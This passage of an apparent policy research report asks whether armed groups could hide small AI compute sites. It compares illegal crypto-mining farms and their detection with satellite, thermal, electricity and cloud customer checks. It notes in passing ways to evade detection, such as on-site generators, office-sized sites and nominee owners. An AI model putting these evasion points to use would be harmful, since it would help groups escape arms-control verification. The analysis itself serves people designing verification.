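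In Lebanon, Yemen, Libya and Sudan, the lack of reports is weaker evidence, because war and restricted access make investigation difficult in much of the region and local journalists who inspect a militia's building take a serious risk. The closest parallel to power-intensive computing under armed protection is cryptocurrency mining, which uses different chips. A search that finds nothing is fairly good evidence against a large, well-connected AI data centre, because many suppliers and workers would know about it, but it is almost no evidence against a single server in an office.

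## What does illegal cryptocurrency mining show about hidden computing?

Police and electricity companies have found thousands of illegal cryptocurrency farms, many of them no bigger than a site with 100 H100s. They found many of these farms because of stolen electricity or a tip. The few accounts of farms with armed protectors suggest that officials knew about them and could not or would not close them. An AI site of the same size would probably be harder to find, mainly because its owners could afford to pay the electricity bill.

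### Why a mining farm resembles an AI site

Bitcoin miners earn new bitcoins by guessing numbers. Their machines test each guess with a short calculation called a hash, and the first miner to get a result that fits the network's rule receives the coins. More guesses per second mean a better chance, so miners fill buildings with machines and run them day and night. *A Survey of Different Methods for Miner Detection* (Shakoor, 2024) describes five generations of mining hardware, from ordinary processors to today's chips, which can only compute hashes.

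From outside, a mining farm looks much like a small data centre. It draws steady power, gives off heat and needs noisy fans. Official figures from Iran and Dagestan, in southern Russia, imply that each mining machine draws 2 to 3.6 kW. A hundred H100s draw 100 kW, as much as 28 to 50 mining machines.

### Libya

Libya's central bank banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2018, and the economy ministry banned imports of mining machines in 2022. No law makes mining itself a crime, according to Tripoli legal expert Nadia Mohammed, quoted in The New Arab's *Libya cracks down on illegal bitcoin mining amid rapid sector growth* (2025). Miners are usually prosecuted for related offences, such as using electricity illegally or importing banned equipment.

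Miners come to Libya for its electricity, which can cost as little as $0.004 per kilowatt-hour, a fortieth of the American average. In April 2024 authorities in Benghazi seized more than 1,000 machines that were reportedly earning $45,000 a month. At Libya's lowest price, a thousand machines would use roughly $6,000 to $10,000 worth of electricity a month. At the American average, the same electricity would cost at least $230,000, and the farm would lose money.

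The evidence that armed groups protect Libyan mining farms is thin. Libyan Express' *Libya’s crypto boom goes underground*, an opinion article with unnamed sources, links the farms to militias loyal to Saddam Haftar, a son of the commander who controls eastern Libya. The militias allegedly provide guarded premises, electricity and internet access in return for a share of the profits. An unnamed official says local authorities are "either powerless or unwilling to intervene", which leaves open whether they tolerate the farms or cannot stop them. Yousef's *Blame It on the Bitcoin*, an article for CSIS, reports that some analysts have also traced mining to buildings that house government offices.

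Security forces do raid mining farms. In 2023 they arrested 50 Chinese nationals and seized an estimated 100,000 machines. In November 2025 nine people received three-year prison sentences for mining inside a steel factory in Zliten. Accounts of these raids seldom explain what led officers to the sites. Heat surveys may not help much, since Mohammed says most operators work in fortified compounds whose concrete masks the heat.

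### Iran

Iran legalised mining in 2019 to earn foreign currency under sanctions. Licensed miners pay a higher electricity price and must sell their coins to the central bank, according to JCFA's *The Black-Market Drain* (2025). Unlicensed miners use subsidised household, farm or factory connections, or bypass the meter. On 2 December 2026 parliament approved the first article of a bill that would make unlicensed miners repay two to four times the cost of the energy and forfeit their machines, with possible prison for repeat offenders. The bill may still change or fail, since the vote reported in *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026), by the Russian news agency Prime, was on that article.

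The alleged protector in Iran is the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of the armed forces with large business interests. Middle East Forum's *How Iran’s Cryptocurrency Gamble Empowers the Revolutionary Guards and Drains the State* says that the energy ministry tried to shut an illegal farm in 2021 and the Guards resisted with weapons. The ministry then asked the intelligence ministry for help but got no answer. The next year, parliament passed a law that lets military institutions set up their own electricity connections. The Forum is an advocacy group hostile to the Guards, and its article doesn't say where the confrontation took place. An Associated Press story carried by Naharnet (2024) is more cautious. It reports that the United States and Israel have targeted bitcoin wallets allegedly linked to the Guards, which suggests that the Guards may mine bitcoin.

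The Guards are part of the state, so a mining farm they ran would not count as non-state use. The reported confrontation is still relevant, because inspectors could likewise know the address of a militia's site and be unable to enter.

Iran's state electricity company probably doesn't trust its own data to find every illegal mining farm, because it has offered the public rewards for tips. In August 2024 the company's head, Mostafa Rajabi, said there were about 230,000 unlicensed machines, and the company offered $725 to anyone who reported a farm. A later article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, *Iran Menyiapkan Rencana Penindakan Baru yang Menargetkan Penambangan Kripto Ilegal*, gives a reward of only about $24 and counts 427,000 machines, more than 95% of them unlicensed. *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026) reports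 that officials were still offering rewards in June 2026.

### Do the official figures make sense?

Libya's prime minister, Abdul Hamid Dbeibah, has said that illegal mining wastes between 1,000 and 1,500 MW "per operation". The New Arab prints this next to an estimate that the whole sector uses 0.855 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Dividing the annual figure by the hours in a year gives the average power:

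0.855 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 98 MW

So one operation would use 10 to 15 times as much power as the entire sector and need at least 280,000 machines. The power station at Zawiya, in western Libya, has a capacity of about 1,300 MW, according to the Associated Press's *Drone strike in western Libya torches a power substation, triggering outages* (2026). A large licensed farm at Rafsanjan in Iran reportedly used only about 175 MW.

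Dbeibah may have meant all the farms together. That is physically possible, but it would be a fifth to nearly a third of Libya's average output, if 98 MW is about 2% of that output, as estimated. An official at the state electricity company gave a higher figure of more than 2,000 MW "per transaction", which makes no sense as a unit.

The lower estimate, 98 MW, also has problems. Yousef puts Bitcoin's worldwide use at 97 TWh a year and Libya's share of mining in 2021 at 0.6%, which comes to only 66 MW. Estimates of national shares often start from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their guesses and split the reward. The University of Cambridge's mining map extrapolates from data that some pools supply, according to the *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024). Miners who hide their location would be counted in another country, so Libya's true figure could be well above 98 MW.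 The 100,000 machines in the 2023 raid would have drawn 200 to 360 MW if all had been running, so either that count is too high, many machines were idle, or the estimate for the sector is too low.

Estimates for Iran vary less. Elliptic, a company that analyses cryptocurrency payments, estimated in 2021 that 4.5% of Bitcoin mining took place there, which corresponded to roughly 600 MW. The 427,000 machines would use more than 1,400 MW, and the energy ministry has given figures as high as 2,000 MW, which the Middle East Forum thinks may be inflated. *Investigating the Cryptocurrency Mining Loads High Penetration Impact on Electric Power Grid*, an academic case study, attributes about 2.8% of the country's electricity consumption to mining.

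The electricity company has at times blamed illegal mining for 15% to 20% of the power shortage. The Forum puts the shortage at up to 15,000 MW in cold seasons and 25,000 MW in hot ones. Even 2,000 MW of illegal mining would account for only 13% of the cold-season shortage and 8% of the hot-season shortage. The company's claim could hold in a milder month, when the shortage is smaller.

Governments have a reason to choose high estimates of mining's electricity use. Libya can meet only two-thirds of its peak summer demand, and its generating capacity has declined since 2013, long before mining became popular there. The Associated Press' *Protesters storm key Libya energy complex as blackout fears grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 protesters demanded Prime Minister Dbeibah's resignation over the blackouts. A prime minister in that position would rather blame secret miners than years of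 neglect. In TRT World's *Why is Bitcoin being blamed for power outages across Iran?*, the head of an Iranian mining company, who has an obvious interest in a low number, says his own government also shifts blame to miners and puts mining at 0.5% of the country's electricity.

Some officials may also prefer to undercount, for instance if they share in the profits. Official totals are therefore poor evidence of how much computing is hidden, since they could be too high or too low. Comparisons with household electricity use are also unreliable. Tehran's distribution company equated 3.4 MW of mining with 10,000 households, while the company in Dagestan equated 3.2 MW with up to 1,500.

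### How officials find farms

Mining farms are easiest to find in homes where the meter records all the electricity used. Shakoor explains that a utility can compare a customer's consumption with the same period a year earlier, and a household that has started mining stands out. The method fails if the miner bypasses the meter. It also fails if a factory shuts an unprofitable production line and runs mining machines on the power it saves, because the factory's total consumption barely changes.

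For bypassed meters, the utility can put a reference meter on the line that supplies a district:

unexplained use = electricity sent to the district − total on customers' meters − normal losses

A large unexplained gap between the power supplied and the power metered means somebody is taking power without paying. This check works well only if every customer has a smart meter with an accurate clock, but a crude version needs much less equipment. In Makhachkala, Dagestan's capital, engineers noticed an overloaded line and found a private mining farm behind it. Losses on the network had reached about 70%, according to ForkLog's *Illegal Mining Farm Overloads Power Grid in Makhachkala*. The check detects only theft, so it would miss a computing site that pays for its electricity.

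Other methods detect the machines themselves. In *The detection of illicit cryptocurrency mining farms with innovative approaches*, Dindar and Gül (2022) propose identifying mining hardware by the distinctive electrical noise it sends back into the supply. Shakoor objects that other devices produce similar disturbances, and that signals from many customers merge on a shared line. In *Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen electricity*, Ngo (2025) reports that Malaysian teams fly drones to look for unusual heat and carry handheld power sensors. Some investigations there began when neighbours complained about strange birdsong, which turned out to be recordings that covered the noise of the machines.

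Engineers in Dagestan tested for mining more directly. After residents of two villages, Balakhani and Maidanskoye, complained about power cuts, the electricity company had internet and mobile providers briefly disconnect the villages and measured the load before and after. Alper reports in *Russian Power Engineers Develop New Solutions to Hunt Illegal Crypto Miners* that the load fell by 3.2 MW, from which the company inferred about 900 machines. Fewer than 900 families live there, so the drop was more than 3.5 kW per family, far too much for routers and televisions. Mining machines stop when disconnected because they need a constant supply of new work. A downloaded AI model would keep running, so this test would not detect it.

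The table shows the average size of mining farms in several official counts. Its figures use assumed power draws of 1 kW per H100 and, for Malaysia, 2 to 3.6 kW per mining machine.

| Where and when | What officials reported finding | Average site | H100s with the same power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Iran, 18 months around 2020** | 1,620 farms using 250 MW | 154 kW | About 150 |
| **Tehran province, up to late 2025** | 104 farms with 1,465 machines, using 3.4 MW | 32 kW | About 30 |
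| **Malaysia, 2022 to May 2026** | 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids | 25 machines | About 50 to 90 |

So local authorities, with customer records and inspectors who can enter buildings, regularly find sites that are far too small for satellite searches.

These counts probably include few farms with powerful protectors. Naharnet describes near-daily Iranian reports of police raids on individual farms, while researchers have to infer the Guards' suspected role in mining from foreign sanctions. Raid statistics can show how the police find ordinary thieves, but they are much less useful for studying a militia's site, which local police may know about and leave alone.

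### How often does detection succeed?

No published field trial seems to measure what share of hidden mining farms a utility finds from electricity data. Such a trial would need to know how many farms there were to find, and the published results lack that number.

Kuwait offers the clearest before-and-after figures. In April 2025 officials targeted homes in Al-Wafrah, where the electricity ministry had said about 100 homes were used for mining. Some of them used up to 20 times the normal amount of electricity. After the operation, electricity use in the area fell by 55% according to The Star's *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025), or by 60% according to Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025). If mining caused the whole 55% drop, the farms had been using more power than everyone else in the area combined.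 The raids clearly hit real farms, but the drop doesn't show how many they missed. A farm using less power in a busier district would have been much harder to notice.

Malaysia has far more cases and the same gap. *Illegal crypto mining costs TNB RM4.57b* reports a ministry's count of 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025, with losses to the national electricity company of RM4.57 billion, or about RM330,000 per site. DW reports that these are premises the company had detected, so the count can't show how many it missed. ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) gives the cumulative total of raids and counts 629 arrests, roughly one for every five raids. Even when officials find the machines, they often don't catch anyone, and a search for an AI site's real user could end the same way.

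Developers of detection software report better numbers. South Ural State University in Russia claims 98% accuracy for a smart-meter method that looks for miners posing as ordinary households, according to www1.ru's *Russian Miners Face Hard Times* (2025). This is not a field result, and such a figure can be misleading when miners are rare. If 100 of 100,000 customers mine and the method classifies 98% of each group correctly, it would find 98 miners and wrongly flag 1,998 other customers, about 20 false alarms for every miner found. Amiri and Askari (2022), in *Illegal Miner Detection based on Pattern Mining*, developed a related method with an Iranian distribution company, using power and voltage readings. Shakoor considers false alarms the main difficulty with this approach, because water pumps and electric heaters produce similar readings.

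Data from Iran allow a very rough estimate of how much mining authorities find, because Elliptic's figure for total mining doesn't depend on police work. Authorities claimed to have closed farms using 250 MW over 18 months, about 40% of Elliptic's 600 MW. But that total includes licensed farms, and owners can buy new machines and reopen after a raid, so the closures may count the same operation twice. More recently, inspectors in Tehran province found 1,465 machines, less than 0.4% of the unlicensed machines that officials believe exist nationwide. Unless the province has very little of Iran's mining, they missed most of what was there.

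### Where the comparison breaks down

Anyone can calculate how many guesses the world's Bitcoin miners make per second, because the network adjusts the difficulty of the guessing to keep new blocks of transactions coming at a steady pace. Researchers can divide that total among countries, though imperfectly, and compare a country's share with the mining its police have found. AI computing has no public ledger, and a server running a downloaded model isn't included in any count, so nobody could tell from such a comparison that a country had more hidden AI capacity than its inspectors had found.

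Miners also have to stay in contact with the network, usually through a pool. This creates little traffic, which is why *Crypto-Hotwire* (2021), a study at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found mining very hard to detect. But the contact is regular, and investigators can watch for connections to known pools unless the miner encrypts or reroutes them. A private AI model doesn't need to contact a pool, and remote users who send it text generate little data. Training on a large collection of text or video would involve transferring more data, at least once.

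Modern mining chips cannot run AI models, so the hundreds of thousands of mining machines in Iran and Libya could not be used for AI. The buildings could be more useful, because a militia that already protected a mining farm would have power, cooling and guards in place, though it would still have to get the accelerators. ChinaTechNews reports that American mining companies such as CleanSpark and MARA are converting their grid connections for AI data centres. No public report seems to describe a protected farm in Libya or Iran being converted for AI.

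Money probably explains most of the difference in numbers. A mining machine earns coins from its first day, and its owner needs no customers or special skills, so new farms appear after every raid. Miners also have to sell their coins, which leaves evidence because exchanges and investigators can follow payments from a wallet. An AI model that translates propaganda may save a group work, but it earns no money by itself. Far fewer groups would want a site for running such a model, and those that had one might have no income from it to trace.

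Finally, mining is attractive only where electricity is very cheap or free, which pushes miners towards stealing it. For AI, electricity is a minor cost. A month's electricity for the 100 H100s discussed earlier would cost around $11,500 at the average American price, compared with $216,000 to rent the chips. A group that could pay for the hardware would have little reason to bypass the meter and risk an inspection by the electricity company. If it only ran a downloaded model on one eight-chip server, the load would peak at about 10 kW and be much lower when nobody was using the model. In an office, hotel or workshop, that load could be mistaken for air conditioning.

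## Which detection methods have been proposed, and can they find a hidden site from outside?

Analysts can usually find a 10 MW AI site from outside if its owners aren't hiding it. No published method can reliably do this for a 100 kW site, which holds 100 H100s, because the building looks and uses electricity like an ordinary business. Researchers have proposed many other ways to verify limits on AI computing, but most need a state to declare its sites or admit inspectors, and a state that tolerates a hidden group has little reason to do either.

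### What researchers have proposed

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and sorts them by whose cooperation they need. The last column of the table is an inference about a state that tolerates an armed group.

| Group | Methods | Whose cooperation they need | Effect of a tolerant host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **National technical means** | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | In principle, nobody's in the suspected country | Satellites still work, but electricity and customs records are harder to get. |
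| **Access-dependent methods** | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | The suspected state's | The state can keep inspectors out of the data centre. |
| **Hardware-dependent methods** | Chip location tracking, automatic reports from chips | The chip makers' | Little, but only for chips with the necessary features. |

Of the methods on the list, only remote sensing and energy monitoring are ways to search for the site itself without the host's permission. Whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence all depend on people or records.

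The precedents that Wasil and colleagues cite for satellite imagery involve places that analysts already knew about, not unknown buildings in a city, so they are less encouraging than they look. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses images to check what states have told it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. The Open Nuclear Network, a research group, used them to find new tunnelling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

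Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The first three only help with chips that already carry the equipment or that inspectors can reach. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem and list satellite images only as a less robust supplement to the six layers.

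Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three tasks: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, stopping new chips from escaping the monitoring system, and finding hidden capacity. They expect the third task to become infeasible first as sites shrink. Of the eight proposals they compare, six include satellite surveillance, five include aircraft and five include electricity monitoring. The proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, which both set compute limits, contain no method for finding hidden sites.

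These proposals mostly concern governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* identifies two threats: countries that stay outside the agreement, and secret state-backed projects in countries that have joined. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms, including one group aimed at covert projects by parties to an agreement.

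A method that can find a government's hidden site could still miss a militia's, because a militia has much less hardware to hide, even if it may be worse at keeping secrets.

### Reading a satellite image

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how analysts recognise a large data centre in ordinary satellite photographs. Most of the features are visible at a resolution of 50 centimetres, meaning that each pixel covers a square of ground 50 centimetres wide. An analysis goes roughly like this:

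1. Find the main hall, usually the largest building on the site, with a flat and often pale roof. If only lorries and loading areas surround it, it is probably a warehouse.
2. Look for electrical equipment. A substation is typically an open grey lot with transformers and thin steel frames. Backup generators are rows of narrow boxes without fans.
3. Identify the cooling equipment. Cooling towers have large round fans. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans, which are generally distinct only at resolutions finer than 30 centimetres.
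4. Count the cooling units and estimate how much heat they can remove.

The last step works because nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat:

site power ≈ number of cooling units × heat that each unit removes

The result is approximate even for a famous site. For Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Epoch AI's version of this calculation gives between 200 and 500 MW, while the published capacity is 300 MW. That is accurate enough to show that Colossus is a large data centre, but nobody could spot 100 extra chips there by counting fans.

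Imagery works well for checking public claims about a site. In April 2025 the developer of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centres without prior leads. It concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and warns that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without the usual visible features. Large sites also vary, and in hot, dry countries the substation may be indoors.

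Construction is much easier to see than operation because it changes a wide area of ground over many months. A group that puts servers in an existing warehouse or office skips construction. Once the servers are running, there may be nothing to photograph except parked cars, which show only that people are at work.

Epoch AI, which runs the leading public search for AI data centres, looks for candidates in news reports, permits and company documents, then uses satellite imagery to confirm them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the project's first 13 sites, all in the United States, held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the compute delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia by 4 August 2026.

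This map covers sites whose owners generally want customers and investors to know about them. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centres will be too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant compute. A militia's site would be a thousandth of that size and might have no permits. Epoch AI also says even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses the computers inside.

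*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also starts from known addresses, then uses high-resolution images to check that each point falls on a plausible building. It warns that images can be out of date and that an address may lead to the wrong building on a campus.

The Federation of American Scientists gives image prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, depending on factors such as resolution. At the lowest price, a single set of images covering the whole country would cost about $160,000 for Lebanon and $6.6 million for Iraq. An intelligence agency could afford either, but its analysts would still have to know what to look for.

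### What changes between 10 MW and 100 kW

Cooling equipment is the best clue visible from above, but it looks more ordinary at smaller sites. The table shows how Koopmanschap and Barten describe the equipment at different site sizes and how they rate each detection method. Their ratings assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. The data centre counts come from *Compute at Scale*, a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, and include sites that do no AI work.

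| | 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | 1,000 H100-equivalents (1 MW) | 100 H100-equivalents (100 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical cooling** | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Air-cooled chillers | Common air conditioning |
| **Similar equipment elsewhere** | Mostly very large buildings | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | 43% of US commercial buildings |
| **Data centres of at least this size worldwide** | 335 to 1,325 | Somewhere between the other two counts | 10,000 to 30,000 |
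| **Satellites** | Work | Fail | Fail |
| **Aircraft and drones** | Work | Partly work | Fail |
| **Electricity records** | Partly work | Partly work | Fail |

A 10 MW site stands out to an analyst because its cooling equipment is unusually large for its building. The type of cooling tower it would use is economical only above 5 to 10 MW. Among US commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres, 43% have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. But the 10,000 H100-equivalents at such a site fit into roughly 2,000 square metres.

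This clue can fail because some large data centres use air-cooled chillers, and Colossus has both these and cooling towers. An air-cooled chiller rated at 300 refrigeration tons, a common industry unit, removes roughly 1 MW of heat. A 10 MW site without cooling towers would need about ten of them, which would still look unusual beside a 2,000-square-metre building.

A 1 MW site needs only one or two chillers, which are long metal boxes also found on hospitals and hotels. Their appearance doesn't show whether they are cooling servers. A 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre container, with outdoor units like those of many other commercial buildings. If the servers are in an office instead, there is no container to see.

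Koopmanschap and Barten base their comparisons on American building surveys. A chiller might be more conspicuous in a small Sudanese town than in Ohio, so a 1 MW site there could be somewhat easier to find than the ratings imply. This is unlikely to help much with a 100 kW site, because shops and offices in hot countries also use air conditioning.

The 10 MW limit rests mainly on a test of Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

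Four misses are enough to show that the program has trouble with small sites, but not to say where the trouble starts. With no site between 3.2 and 10 MW in the sample, the real limit could be anywhere in that range. The program might also be less hopeless below 10 MW than its record suggests. If it could find half of all small sites, the chance of missing four in a row would be:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

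That is unlikely but possible. The perfect record above 10 MW is hard to interpret too, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large sites were in the sample. If there were 30, a program that misses one large site in ten would have about a 4% chance of finding them all. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

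Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bench CLS*, tested automatic recognition on a much larger collection: 18,756 satellite images of infrastructure at a resolution of 10 metres. They had seven AI models sort the images into types such as airports, substations and data centres. The best result for data centres was an F1 score of 77.6%. F1 combines the share of real data centres that a model recognises with the share of its "data centre" labels that are correct:

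F1 = 2 × share recognised × share correct ÷ (share recognised + share correct)

If the share of data centres the model recognised equalled the share of its labels that were right, both would be 77.6%. The researchers kept the test areas separate from the training areas, so the models could not score well just by memorising a neighbourhood.

Finding a hidden site would still be much harder than this task. Each image was centred on infrastructure that volunteers had already marked on OpenStreetMap, a public map. The models had to tell data centres from airports and power plants, but not from the millions of shops, schools and houses that a real search would include. A 12-metre container is also barely longer than one pixel in these images.

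These limits all assume that the owner is not hiding the site. If the owner is hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out an undiscovered site even at 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one that large would be difficult to conceal. They instead try to set an upper limit by counting chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million with no known owner. A hidden cluster could not have more than those million chips if every known owner's chips are where they should be, but the smuggling cases give some reason to doubt that they are. Even if the limit holds, it is about 10,000 times the size of a site with 100 H100s.

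*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that developers can spread work over small sites, though less efficiently, so a limit on site size alone is weak.

### Heat and aerial images

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because heat is hard to hide. An infrared sensor measures the radiation that warm surfaces give off, so an analyst can look for a building that is hotter than its surroundings. A data centre that runs all night should still be warm after neighbouring roofs have cooled.

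Heat per square metre matters more than total heat. Full midday sun delivers about 1 kW per square metre. A 10 MW site covering 2,000 square metres releases five times that, so it should be conspicuous if the sensor has a view of where the heat comes out. Servers drawing 100 kW in a hotel with a 1,000-square-metre roof would add only 0.1 kW per square metre, and the hotel's kitchen, laundry and air conditioning also give off heat. Most of the servers' heat would leave through cooling units rather than the roof.

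Limited resolution also makes small sites harder to detect. The satellite company SatVu, which has observed a cryptocurrency mining site in Texas, claims a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night, according to DataCentreNews UK. A standard 12-metre container is narrower than one of these pixels, so its heat would blend with that of the ground beside it. SatVu also says that a future group of satellites could photograph the same place up to 20 times a day. Frequent images would help analysts tell equipment that runs continuously from a bakery that runs its ovens before dawn, but not AI servers from mining machines or a cold store.

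Aircraft and drones can get much closer. They can take images with a resolution of a few centimetres and photograph a building from the side, which makes it easier to identify a chiller or an exhaust. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to determine when a data centre has started running and what cooling it has.

The best-known success of aerial imagery is again at Colossus. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a flight commissioned in the spring of 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after the public complained. The people who commissioned the flight already knew where the site was, and the aeroplane could legally fly there.

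Malaysian police can use drones against illegal miners because the state wants to find them. An armed group's site may be in a country that refuses overflights or in territory the group defends, so a foreign government would have to fly covertly or rely on satellites. Even with permission to fly, a camera shows only the exterior of the building, and a 100 kW site looks ordinary from outside.

### Electricity records

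Electricity monitoring requires access to the utility's records. An investigator searches them for customers with a high load that changes little between day and night, then excludes those with a known reason for it, such as hospitals and paper mills. At 1 kW per H100, a remaining customer with a steady load of 1 MW could be running up to 1,000 H100s, or could be using the power for something else.

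Wasil and colleagues warn that such rough measurements may detect only large violations, and that estimating the amount of computing from electricity use needs more research.

Even a 10 MW load does not prove that a site is running AI. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 US cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters, chip factories and large university campuses also use a lot of power around the clock. Some hotels and cold-storage warehouses use about 1 MW, and a large share of ordinary mid-size businesses, of which the United States has millions, use about 100 kW.

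A steady load is also a better sign of training than of running a model, because training keeps chips busy day and night. If a propaganda office uses a model mainly during working hours, the servers' load will rise in the morning and fall in the evening, like that of any other office. So this method is weakest at detecting groups that only run models, which is what armed groups would most plausibly do.

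An outside government may also be unable to get the electricity records. Wasil and colleagues suggest that it could obtain grid data through espionage or install its own measuring devices. Espionage might work against a national electricity company, but measuring one neighbourhood's supply would require people there. A cooperative utility makes detection easier, as it did in the mining raids, but a state that tolerates the site could tell its utility not to share the data.

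A site with its own generator may not appear in the utility's records at all. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a relatively straightforward way to defeat electricity monitoring at any size. However, the generator's fuel deliveries could reveal the site. At a typical 0.27 litres of diesel per kWh, a 100 kW site would burn about 650 litres a day and a 10 MW site about 65,000. The larger site would need about two full tanker lorries every day, which neighbours could notice and satellites could detect. The smaller one could manage with a modest delivery each week, and its generator might not stand out in places where the power fails every summer afternoon, because many businesses there have one.

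Monitoring internet traffic isn't enough to find a hidden site either, because the heavy traffic of a training job runs between chips inside the building. Downloads and software updates create some outside traffic, but it is modest and irregular.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose there are 20,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, the middle of Pilz and Heim's range, and ten of them are hidden sites that belong to armed groups. A test catches 90% of hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would produce:

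true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 19,990 × 0.01 ≈ 200

Only about one alarm in 23 would be real, even though the test is far better than any yet demonstrated for a 100 kW site. As in the earlier smart-meter example, this is because ordinary sites greatly outnumber hidden ones, here by about 2,000 to one.

Whether 200 false alarms are acceptable depends on whether investigators can inspect the flagged buildings. A government with inspectors could check 209 buildings in its own country within a few months. If the alarms are spread over several states that refuse entry, investigators can't resolve most of them, and an accusation based on the test alone would usually be wrong.

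The example also makes the search easier by assuming that somebody already has a list of 20,000 data centres that includes the hidden sites. A site in an unmarked office would not be on the list, so a thorough search would have to cover buildings of every kind. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* used a map with more than 64 million American buildings. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise 640,000 false alarms. To reduce that to 200, the test could wrongly flag only about three buildings in a million.

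Combining methods would help. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that images and electricity records are independent sources, so a building that looks normal may still have an unusual load. If a second test with the same accuracy checked the 209 flagged sites, about eight of the nine hidden sites and only two of the 200 ordinary ones would still be flagged. But this calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Both could easily flag a cold store, because refrigeration requires large cooling units and creates a steady electricity load. The actual improvement would therefore be smaller, and at 100 kW neither test has shown anything like the assumed accuracy.

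Prior information improves the odds more reliably. Suppose an informant or a company register leads investigators to 40 buildings connected with a militia's businesses, and one of those buildings contains the servers. The same test would have a 90% chance of flagging the right building and would raise, on average, fewer than one false alarm, because it would be checking only 39 innocent buildings instead of 19,990.

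With a short list of buildings, investigators could also use methods that would be useless for a national search. Sensors near a building can pick up noise, vibration from fans and compressors, or electromagnetic emissions from computers. They may also reveal an underground site hidden from cameras. Koopmanschap and Barten class these sensors as tools for confirming a suspicion, because someone must first place them close to the building. Getting that close may be harder than identifying the building if an armed group controls the territory.

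## Can a cloud provider recognise a concealed customer or workload?

A cloud provider knows almost exactly how much compute each customer rents, and it can often tell whether the chips are training a model. It knows much less about who is behind the customer. If an armed group rents one server, the provider needs to know the customer's identity to recognise the problem, because nearly anyone else could legally run the same model on the same server.

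### How a customer check works

A know-your-customer check starts with what the customer claims. The provider takes a name, an address and a payment method, compares them with identity documents or a company register, and asks who owns or controls the company. It then checks all of those names against sanctions lists. If something seems risky, it can ask what the chips are for and where the money comes from. It should repeat the check when the ownership or the use changes.

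*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) reports that providers already collect most of the information needed to identify customers, including identity documents, bank and tax details, and login locations, devices and languages. But customers can falsify much of it. By 2024, websites claimed to use AI to make convincing pictures of fake identity cards, and the same technique could produce fake company documents.

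A successful check shows that a company exists and that somebody registered it, but not that the registered owner makes the decisions. A relative who holds the shares on behalf of a militia commander would pass with genuine papers. For such cases, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banks, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer or its beneficial owner. They consider this practical because very few customers rent enough compute to train a frontier model. A great many customers rent only about eight chips, and a private investigation of one could easily cost more than the provider earns from the account.

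A reseller rents capacity in bulk and passes it on to its own customers, so the company that owns the chips may know only the reseller. The company must then rely on the reseller's check to identify the real user. This is why the identity rule that the US government proposed in 2024 would extend to American providers' foreign resellers.

Payment details help more, because a card or bank transfer leads to someone whose identity a bank has also checked. That person may still be a front for someone else, or the victim if the account was hijacked.

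### What banking experience suggests

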